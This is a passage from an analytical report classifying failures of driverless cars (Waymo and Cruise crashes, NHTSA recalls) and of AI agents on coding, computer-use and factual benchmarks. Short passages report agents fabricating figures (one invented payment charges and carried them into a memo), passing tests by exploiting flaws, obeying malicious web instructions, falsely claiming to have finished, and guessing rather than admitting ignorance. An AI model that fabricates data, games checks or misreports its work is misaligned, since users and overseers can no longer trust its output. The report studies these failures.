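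Front-to-rear crashes fell least. Their rate roughly halved, but other crashes fell much further, so front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17 percent in the human benchmark. In most of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often, though the second difference could be due to chance.

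Operators write their own crash reports and have an interest in how those reports read. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort the reports from every US operator of automated driving systems (ADS). In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, working from the operators' descriptions, classified only 7 of them that way. Teoh and colleagues also relied on those descriptions, so their 91 percent may make Waymo look better than it is. But when Jang used the recorded points of contact instead, automated cars in the more serious rear-end crashes still struck another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

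Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the difference in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent.

### Tempe and San Francisco

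Two crashes shaped public opinion of driverless cars more than any statistic did. Teoh and colleagues say the crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible.

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labelled her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never registered that she was steadily crossing the road. It identified an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in such cases, for fear of false alarms. The safety driver, whose job was to take over,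 had been looking at a phone.

The software made a knowledge error, although the wrong labels suggest a perception error. The NTSB found that it made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so the right label might not have led to the right prediction. The NTSB gave the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor oversight. Uber had given the driver the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge warned about.

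The San Francisco crash began on October 2, 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise said the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so tried to pull over out of traffic. This was a perception error, because the car misread what it had hit and where. Pulling over would have been sensible after a scrape along the door. A person who had just seen a woman land in front of the car would be very unlikely to make that mistake. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA, which led to a settlement with the agency in 2024.

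### Waymo's recalls

A company that recalls a vehicle must file a Part 573 report with NHTSA. Waymo leaves the cause field empty in its reports, but it often describes the defects in enough detail to classify them.

In May 2024 a Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this type of crash required several faults together, including perception software that gave the pole a low "damage score" and a map that lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. Correcting either fault would have prevented the crash. It counts as a perception error here because perception is considered before knowledge when classifying failures.

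Waymo's cars also hit gates, chains and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to either how the software detected the object or how it responded. The collisions could therefore have come from perception errors, judgement errors or a mixture.

Two other recalls involve clearer judgement errors. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a Waymo in Phoenix that came up behind a pickup being towed backwards and at an angle in December 2023. The car detected the pickup but wrongly predicted where it would go, and hit it. In April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit, an empty Waymo detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed. The interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*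 (2026) was to keep the cars away from places and weather where they might meet such a flood, which prevents the accident without improving the cars' judgement.

Freeway construction zones proved harder to fix. In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix made a perception error: they drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks without recognising them. On May 18, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its software failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in late June.

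In November, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after further incidents, and the company stopped driving on freeways nationwide, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It then issued another recall for closed lanes, for which it had no remedy yet, and one for intersections where police direct traffic. The police recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The software may have dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight, which would be a knowledge error, but the public account is too brief to be sure. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the two recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles.

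### The school buses

The longest-running problem is that Waymo's cars repeatedly pass stopped school buses, which is illegal while the bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The cars usually detected the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for it, calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to obstruct buses, but the problem started with an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

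If the questions are asked in order, this is a knowledge error, because the car acted on a false belief that it was in the way. Waymo fixed it more as a judgement error. The new software no longer ranks keeping clear of other vehicles above waiting for a school bus, so the car should stay put even if it still holds the false belief. The failure wasn't a goal error, since Waymo wanted its cars to give way to buses.

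Waymo finished installing the repair on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that on January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This was another knowledge error, but this time a person had supplied the false information. The car would have done better to stay stopped without asking. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

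Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety engineer, concluded that the recall had not fully solved the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall repair had worked, because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the repair was installed (Claims Journal).

### One fault in every car

In the Phoenix towing accident, the tow truck didn't stop after the collision. A few minutes later a second Waymo came up behind the same pickup and hit it too.

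Two human drivers could do that, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, because one person's lapse doesn't make another's more likely. Waymo's cars, however, run the same software, and in each of these recall reports the estimated share of vehicles with the defect is 100%.

The difference shows up in how much the number of failures varies. Suppose a fleet meets a certain situation *N* times, and the chance of failure is *p* each time. If the failures are independent, as with separate human drivers, then:

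**Expected failures = *Np*, with variance *Np*(1 − *p*)**

Now suppose that there is a chance *p* that the software has a fault that makes every car fail in that situation, and that otherwise none of them do. Then:

**Expected failures = *Np*, with variance *N*²*p*(1 − *p*)**

The average is the same, but the variance is *N* times as large. With 1,000 encounters and a 1 percent chance of failure, both groups average 10 failures. The human drivers will nearly always have between 3 and 18. The fleet will have none 99 times out of 100, and 1,000 failures the other time. Real fleets fall in between, because encounters differ and a fault may show up only at certain angles or speeds.

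This weakens the evidence from past miles. Waymo calculates its margins of error on the assumption that crashes occur independently, which is reasonable for everyday collisions but of little use for estimating the risk from a fault that hasn't been triggered yet. A new software release can also introduce a fault that earlier miles could not have revealed, as happened with the school bus problem. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of the software, and the company acknowledges that separating them would leave too little data for firm conclusions about each.

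Regulators can use the same reasoning. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025 over a single incident in Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, it concluded that similar incidents had very probably happened already. By late November the Austin school district had documented 19, according to an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

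Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident and installed the first school bus repair in every car in less than two weeks. No one can correct human drivers this way, but a shared repair can also fail in every car at once.

### What an average leaves out

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, thinks people should judge driverless cars on data from millions of miles and not on "a single viral video" or an isolated incident, Smart Cities Dive reports. That is sound advice for deciding whether the cars reduce crashes overall, but a crash rate leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault that led to a 2025 recall, or from the closed-lane incidents that led to its November recall, so the rate doesn't include them. Both comparisons also exclude freeways,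 so they would have left out the freeway incidents even if those had caused collisions.

Extra traffic is another omission. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes, but this calculation is wrong and understates the company's case. If a Waymo mile carries a fifth of the risk of a human-driven mile, crashes would rise only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human-driven one. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, however, the ride replaces no driving, and any crash is an additional one.

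Teoh and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own benchmark. They write that crashing less often than people do doesn't make a car "safe", because the human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. That rate reflects how people drive on average rather than how well a person could drive.

### The careful and competent driver

British law uses the more demanding comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. These must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. Officials apply the principles when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle and when monitoring it afterwards. The company behind an authorised vehicle is responsible for how it drives, which is appropriate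 when every car has the same fault.

The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British criminal law, which is whether the driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The average crash rate includes many crashes by people who were breaking that law at the time. A fleet could therefore crash much less often than average, and make the roads safer overall, while still driving worse than the Act requires.

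Nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers, so it's hard to say how much safer than average a fleet would have to be. Waymo uses a similar standard in its own testing, a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict", but says it can't turn this into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. A regulator can still apply the standard to individual situations by asking what a careful driver would have done, whatever the average driver does. For example, a careful driver would wait for the school bus and turn back from the flood.

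Sometimes it is less clear whether the car drove badly. On January 23, 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who had minor injuries (NTSB). Once the child appeared, the car may have reacted as well as any driver could. But a careful driver might already have been going slower, given the conditions NHTSA noted when it opened its investigation: it was morning drop-off, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

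## Failure logs from software agents, weak and strong

Researchers can give many software agents the same tasks, log everything each one does, and read the logs of failed runs to compare how weak and strong models fail. Waymo's record doesn't allow this comparison because it covers only one company's cars. A natural guess is that weak models fail by producing garbled commands and code that won't run, while strong models produce tidy work that turns out to be wrong. If so, execution errors shrink quickly with capability, and judgement errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

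### Six models, one set of repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on tasks from real software projects. An agent receives the project's code, a description of a bug or missing feature, and a list of requirements. It must change the code to pass a set of tests. The reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The failure analysis used 731 of the tasks and limited each run to 50 turns and $2.

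They wrote the failure categories by hand after looking at a sample of runs. GPT-5 then read the last 20 turns of each failed run and picked one category. They took this approach from *SWE-agent* (2024), where automatic labels matched human ones 87 percent of the time in a check of only 15 runs.

The table shows each category's share of a model's failures, calculated from the published counts. The most successful model comes first.

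| Model | Tasks solved | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Tool use | Wrong file | Out of context or looping | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 11% | 8% | 70% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 37% | 23% | 18% | 4% | 8% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 51% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 19% | 30% | 39% | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 33% | 26% | 28% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
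| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 12% | 23% | 42% | 9% | 11% | 3% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that weaker models struggle with syntax, formatting and tools, while the top models struggle to solve complex problems. Opus 4.1 and Qwen3 32B fit that description. Tool use and syntax account for 41 percent of Opus 4.1's failures and 65 percent of Qwen3's, and wrong solutions make up three times as large a share of Opus 4.1's failures as of Qwen3's.

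The other models don't fit this pattern. GPT-5 solved the most tasks, yet tool use and syntax account for 78 percent of its failures, the highest share of the six models. GPT-4o solved very few tasks, but wrong solutions make up a similar share of its failures to Opus 4.1's. Sonnet 4 rarely had trouble with tools or syntax and mostly failed by running out of context or repeating the same steps. On this evidence, the mix of failures depends more on the particular model than on how capable it is.

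The rules of the test explain some of this. A run that never submits anything can't count as a wrong solution, and nearly three quarters of GPT-5's failed runs ended without a submission. The $2 limit also mattered, since many of the failed runs in the table would probably have succeeded with more money. In the main results, apparently without that limit, Sonnet 4 solved 42.7 percent of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 41.8 percent.

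Failure rates give a slightly different picture from shares. Multiplying each share by the model's overall failure rate gives about 31 wrong solutions per 100 tasks for GPT-4o and 29 for Opus 4.1. Tool-use failures fell much further, from about 27 to 14. This pair therefore fits the natural guess that greater capability reduces tool-use failures more than wrong solutions. These rates are rough because the published counts are inconsistent, with 789 failures listed for GPT-4o on only 731 tasks.

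Only one category of failure, going to the wrong file, tracks capability fairly closely. The two weakest models did this in 8 or 9 of every 100 tasks, and the other four did it in fewer than 3.

"Wrong solution" also describes the result, not its cause. An agent can submit a bad repair because it missed a line, lacked a fact or reasoned poorly. When Deng and colleagues removed the list of requirements and the names that the tests expected, GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions if, for example, a function has an unexpected name. An agent that fails this way has made a knowledge error, but a judge reading the log could easily label the failure a wrong solution.

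### Newer models and bigger jobs

A later analysis, *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested models from 2026 on 100 proposals for new features in large systems such as Kubernetes and the Python language. On average, a proposal is 5,000 words long, and the human developers who implemented it changed about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The researchers ran six models with five scaffolds each, except for two combinations that weren't available. The best model, Claude Opus 5, solved only 14 percent of the tasks.

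Each failed task counts as one unit, which the researchers divide among the stages where they found problems. There are 100 tasks, so the units are failures per 100 attempts. Here are the results for the weakest and strongest models in one scaffold, Claude Code. Model strength here means the share of proposed features a model completed across all the scaffolds it ran in.

| Stage where the run went wrong | MiniMax M3 | Claude Opus 5 |
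|---|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 9.4 | 6.9 |
| Planning | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding the code to change | 24.2 | 25.1 |
| Editing | 29.3 | 18.1 |
| Checking the result | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Repair after a failed check | 11.5 | 9.9 |
| Tool use | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Tool-use failures have almost disappeared, even for the weak model, MiniMax M3, and no combination of model and scaffold had more than 1.5 per 100 tasks. Opus 5 made far fewer editing failures than MiniMax M3, but it had as much trouble finding the code to change, and that stage's share of failures rose from 25 to 31 percent. At this stage, the scaffold matters at least as much as the model. MiniMax M3's failures there rose from 24.2 to 36.1 when it ran in Codex instead of Claude Code.

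In nearly all of these cases, the agent changed some of the right files and missed others. Peng and colleagues checked how much this mattered by rerunning three agents with a list of the files in the reference solution and a specification of its interfaces. A rerun like this is much better evidence than a label. Opus 5 solved 34 tasks instead of 14, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25 instead of 3, and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 17 instead of 1.

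An agent that never opened a file it needed to change made a knowledge error. One that opened the file but didn't change it made a perception or judgement error. Both probably happened often, since the agents opened 46 to 86 percent of the files that needed changes but changed only 37 to 65 percent. Even with the extra information, Opus 5 still failed two thirds of the tasks.

### Agents that read the screen

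Agents that operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, have improved quickly. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the best reported success rate on WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, rose from about 14 to 61.7 percent in roughly eighteen months, compared with 78 percent for people. Longer tests have since followed OSWorld, an early benchmark of desktop tasks. On one of these, MyPCBench, where tasks average more than 60 steps, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured success rates from 5.1 percent for OpenCUA-72B to 85.0 percent for GPT-5.5 in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*.

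Ten graduate researchers examined 619 failed runs by six models on these tasks, looking in each run for the earliest uncorrected action that made success impossible. They traced 36.1 percent of the failures to perception, 23.5 percent to stopping at the wrong point, 21.2 percent to planning, and 19.1 percent to execution, which includes misclicks and typing mistakes.

Execution errors seem to shrink fastest. The three strongest models failed 137 of 552 attempts, and the three weakest failed 482. Execution errors account for about 10 percent of the strong group's failures and 20 percent of the weak group's, although both figures give extra weight to runs that continued longer after the mistake. From the weak group to the strong, execution errors therefore fell about sevenfold, from roughly 18 per 100 attempts to 2. All other failures together fell about threefold, from 70 to 22.

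Other researchers disagree about how much misreading and misclicking matter. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a separate category for agents that misidentify a button or get its location wrong. *ElderBench* (2026) covers 63 failures by AutoGLM, a phone agent, on a test designed around older adults. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) covers 80 failures by GPT-5.4.

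| Study | Misreading, misclicking and similar | Planning and other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 36% perception, 19% execution | 21% planning, 24% stopping at the wrong point |
| *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* | 12% | 37% knowledge and planning, 30% stopping too early |
| *ElderBench* | 3% | 33% planning and keeping track, 57% misjudging the request or the agent's own limits |
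| *GUI vs. CLI* | 39% navigating and finding controls | 61% carrying out the workflow |

Much of the disagreement is about how errors are classified. Hu and colleagues count perception among the high-level mistakes that leave the screen looking plausible, whereas the 3 percent figure in *ElderBench* covers only low-level visual and action errors. An agent can find every button and still misread the bank statement it has opened. The tasks also matter, since vague requests give an agent more chances to misjudge what the user wants.

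The mix of failures also differs between models on the same tasks. *EgoUseBench* (2026) compares 604 failures by four models that use a first-person video feed to shop or search on websites.

The most common problem for Kimi and Qwen3.5-27B with this feed was failing to match what the user described or showed to the right item on the site. Terra and DeepSeek more often lost track of which item the user wanted, for instance by pursuing the old item after the user changed the request.

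A misclick usually shows on the next screenshot, so the agent has a chance to correct it. In the runs Hu and colleagues studied, the other mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60 percent surfaced only at the final step. One agent skipped seven real payment records, made up the charges, and carried the invented figures into a memo and a draft post 50 steps later.

Stronger models are only a little better at detecting such mistakes. When the researchers restarted each model partway through its own failed runs, OpenCUA-72B detected a problem in 20 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 38 percent. That difference is small next to the 80-point gap in their success rates. GPT-5.5 then completed the task in only 22 percent of cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5, because the few mistakes it still makes are probably harder to detect.

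### Facts in hand, used badly

An agent can also gather everything it needs and then use it badly. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models on five kinds of task, including changing flights, handling shop returns and managing medical records. They broke each task into small steps and labelled the first step that failed.

The study attributes 75 percent of GPT-4.1's airline failures and 88 percent of its retail failures to misuse of information the agent already had. For example, the agent might pick the wrong item as the most expensive from a list of prices, or change a ticket when the airline's rules in its instructions forbid it. The percentages are doubtful, because the study's own counts are 8 of 12 airline failures (67 percent) and 6 of 11 retail failures (55 percent). By either set of figures, misuse of information was the most common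 kind of failure in both domains.

The researchers then gave the model individual steps it had failed, with only the information each step required. For example, they asked it to average a list of times that it had averaged wrongly during a task. It consistently got such steps right.

These failures don't seem to be knowledge errors. The agent had the facts, and the isolated test showed that it knew how to do the sum, so more information would not have helped. Removing irrelevant text did help. Song and colleagues blame distraction, because during a task the few relevant numbers are mixed in with instructions, earlier messages and the output of other tools. If the agent overlooked a rule or a price, it made a perception error. If it took in the right numbers but compared them badly, it made a judgement error.

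In the test, though, someone had already picked out the relevant numbers and told the model what to do with them, steps the agent has to work out for itself. The result shows that the model knew the arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that distraction was the only problem.

The medical tasks produced real knowledge errors. The record-search tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agent often had no indication that there was more. Failures to find the necessary data made up about 90 percent or more of the medical failures for all three models, including o3, the strongest at reasoning. Better reasoning gives a model little advantage when nothing indicates that the search results are incomplete.

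Song and colleagues changed the tools to report how many records remained. With GPT-4.1, these failures fell from 10 to 0 in 30 medical tasks. But four runs now failed because the agent collected so much data that it reached its limits, and one broke a rule. In the airline and retail tasks, fixing other problems exposed five failures to follow the user's instructions, up from none. Removing one class of failure can make another more common, because the agent then gets far enough to meet later obstacles.

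### Fitting other schemes to the same classes

Several research groups have built failure categories from agent logs. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had experts mark 841 errors in 148 runs. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, sorted failures on several benchmarks into six categories. Albayaydh and colleagues combined 27 papers into six clusters and also summarise MAST, a failure scheme for teams of agents. The table shows where the main categories fit best.

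| Class | MAST | TRAIL | UniACE | Synthesis of 27 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | No separate category | Misread tool output; lost context | Part of "reasoning deficit" | Part of long-task failures |
| Knowledge error | Information not passed between agents | Invented facts; poor retrieval | Part of "reasoning deficit" | Invented tool names and values |
| Judgement error | Stopping too early; poor checking | Wrong choice of tool; poor organisation of tasks | Most of "reasoning deficit" | Plans that break constraints |
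| Goal error | No separate category | Part of "goal deviation" | No separate category | Part of safety failures |
| Execution error | No separate category | Formatting errors | Unreadable output; faulty tool calls | Badly formed tool calls |
| Outside the classes | Vague roles set by designers | Service outages; missing permissions | Step, time and context limits | Faulty benchmarks |

None of the four has a clear category for goal errors. TRAIL's "goal deviation" includes agents that get distracted, and an agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page may have mistaken it for one from the user. More basically, failure logs can miss goal errors because researchers collect the runs that failed a test. An agent that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test counts as a success, and nobody reads its log.

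The broad categories also group together failures that need to be separated here. "Reasoning deficit" accounts for between 32 and 72 percent of failures in the four models Zhu and colleagues compared, but it could contain four of the five classes. Their results for unreadable output are more informative, because they show that some execution errors disappear without any change in the model. When they moved GPT-3.5-Turbo to a common scaffold with structured tool calls, its score on a database test rose from 36.7 to 63.3 percent, apparently because the scaffold could now parse its commands.

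According to Albayaydh and colleagues, agents have improved most at single tool calls, short web tasks and well-defined coding jobs. They have improved less at long tasks, coordinating with other agents, and making plans that must satisfy many constraints at once. On one test, GPT-4 produced acceptable travel plans only 0.6 percent of the time. A later reasoning model reached about 10 percent. The best system reached about 65 percent, but only with separate programs to check the plans. This fits the coding and desktop studies, in which execution errors fall first and poor planning persists longer.

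### How far to trust the labels

Many of these labels come from language models, which are poor at finding the cause of a failure. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 was right 18 percent of the time, the best result of any model tested without extra tools. On TRAIL, the best model correctly identified both the type and the location of an error 11 percent of the time. Picking one category for a whole run, as GPT-5 did for Deng and colleagues, is easier. But GPT-5 saw only the last 20 turns, so it could have missed an early mistake that caused the failure. It also judged its own failures along with those of competing models.

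Models struggle to tell whether a run failed. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 model judges with human reviewers and found that the judges too often accepted an agent's claim to have finished. On the hardest cases, the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time.

People who label failed runs must also decide which mistake to count. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST for single agents and labels each failed run by the earliest failure that made it unsuccessful. Bi and colleagues warn that simply marking the first mistake is misleading, because strong agents often repair early mistakes and then fail for another reason. A rule that works for weak agents may therefore mislabel the failures of strong ones.

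Other researchers count every mistake. Reviewers for Sun and colleagues found reasoning or planning errors in 86 percent of failed runs, but a run could have several labels, so that figure isn't comparable to the 21 percent that Hu and colleagues attribute to planning. The TRAIL runs average almost six errors each. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42 percent of these errors, partly because Deshpande and colleagues added restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes in the coding tasks.

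### When harder tasks replace solved ones

Benchmarks change as models improve. A solution in SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, changes 38 lines on average, compared with about 5,500 in LoLBench. Researchers reasonably drop tasks that every model can solve, but this changes the mix of failures even if the agent stays the same.

Suppose a test contains small and large tasks, and a fraction *h* of them are large. Let *s* and *l* be the rates of one class of failure on small and large tasks, and *S* and *L* the rates of all failures. Then:

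**Failure share = [(1 − *h*)*s* + *hl*] / [(1 − *h*)*S* + *hL*]**

Here is an invented example, with failures per 100 tasks for a single agent.

| | Execution errors | All failures | Execution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks only | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| Large tasks only | 15 | 80 | 19% |
| Old test, 20% large | 11 | 32 | 34% |
| New test, 80% large | 14 | 68 | 21% |

The same agent makes more execution errors on the new test than on the old one, but their share of its failures falls from 34 to 21 percent because the larger tasks give it many more ways to fail.

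This is a reason to distrust comparisons between failure shares from 2024 and 2026. One such comparison would be between *SWE-agent*, where botched edits that the agent couldn't recover from made up 23.4 percent of failures, and LoLBench, where tool use made up a tiny share. LoLBench's low rate of tool-use failures is better evidence of improvement than its low share, because harder tasks should give an agent more chances to misuse a tool. Better scaffolds may still explain some of that improvement.

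Giving every model the same tasks removes most but not all of this problem. GPT-5.5 failed 27 of the MyPCBench tasks and OpenCUA-72B failed 166, so GPT-5.5's failures come from a smaller and probably harder set. Comparing the two models only on the tasks that both failed would show whether they fail differently at the same difficulty.

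## Factual questions and the choice between guessing and admitting ignorance

It is often hard to tell from an agent's log whether the agent lacked a fact or reasoned badly from the facts it had. Questions with a short factual answer, such as a date, name or number, avoid most of this difficulty because they require almost no planning or action.

A wrong answer to a factual question is a knowledge error. It happens when the model lacks the fact and answers anyway, so fixing either failure would prevent it. More capable models usually have more facts, but they aren't necessarily more likely to admit when they lack one.

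### Why models guess

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain such answers in two stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Even if that text contains no errors, the model will produce some, because stating only true things requires telling them from false things that look equally plausible. They prove that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in a half-true, half-false mixture. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday isn't in the training text, a model can't tell the right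 date from the 364 wrong ones. It would misclassify about half of a mixture of such birthdays, so nearly every one it stated would be wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Other errors come from weak models and disappear with better ones. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 returned two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, counted correctly. But a model cannot work out a person's birthday by reasoning.

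In the second stage, post-training, developers try to teach models to admit when they don't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues think benchmarks discourage this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If two models know the same things but only one admits uncertainty, the one that guesses instead will score higher, and developers who rely on such scores will prefer it.

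"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth may give less credit for it than for an answer rated fair despite containing hallucinations. One of the nine is the coding benchmark SWE-bench, where an agent that reports it could not find a repair gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but how much of the guessing it explains is less certain. The paper offers a theory and a survey of benchmarks, and does not include an experiment that trains models under different scoring rules.

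### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold, *t*, stating it in the instructions, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, then:

**Expected score from answering = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)**

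Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer when *p* is greater than *t* and abstain when it is smaller.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 80 percent sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70 percent, its expected score is −0.2 points, so it should abstain. A threshold of 0.9 makes the penalty 9 points, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

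Some human exams already work this way, including several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that the instructions must state the threshold. Otherwise, a model that guesses readily will score best if the penalty for errors is small but lose to a more cautious model if the penalty is large. A model given the threshold can adjust to it. They also want the rule added to established tests such as SWE-bench, since a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh all the other tests that reward guessing.

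Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would make errors, because answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be wrong one time in five. The rule also works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research that found signals of uncertainty in models' internal activity, and training could build on these signals.

### A benchmark that lets models abstain

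Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. One question asks for the heating value of a kind of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. A model that says it would need to look up the value counts as abstaining.

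The models can't search, and their instructions say to answer only if they are confident. The benchmark reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The index, later renamed the net score, is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

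The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50 percent sure. But the instructions don't state that threshold. A model that answers only when it is 90 percent sure follows the instructions but has a lower expected score than if it used the 50 percent threshold.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 percent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had an accuracy of only 16 percent but a hallucination rate of 26 percent. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than twice Haiku's total of about 22, despite its higher accuracy.

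### How errors can fall while guessing rises

An invented example shows how the two failures combine. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 350 | 350 | 50% |
| Model B | 600 | 320 | 80 | 80% |

Model B knows twice as much and makes slightly fewer errors. When it gives an answer, it is right 65 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for model A. But when it can't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The number of errors depends on both failures:

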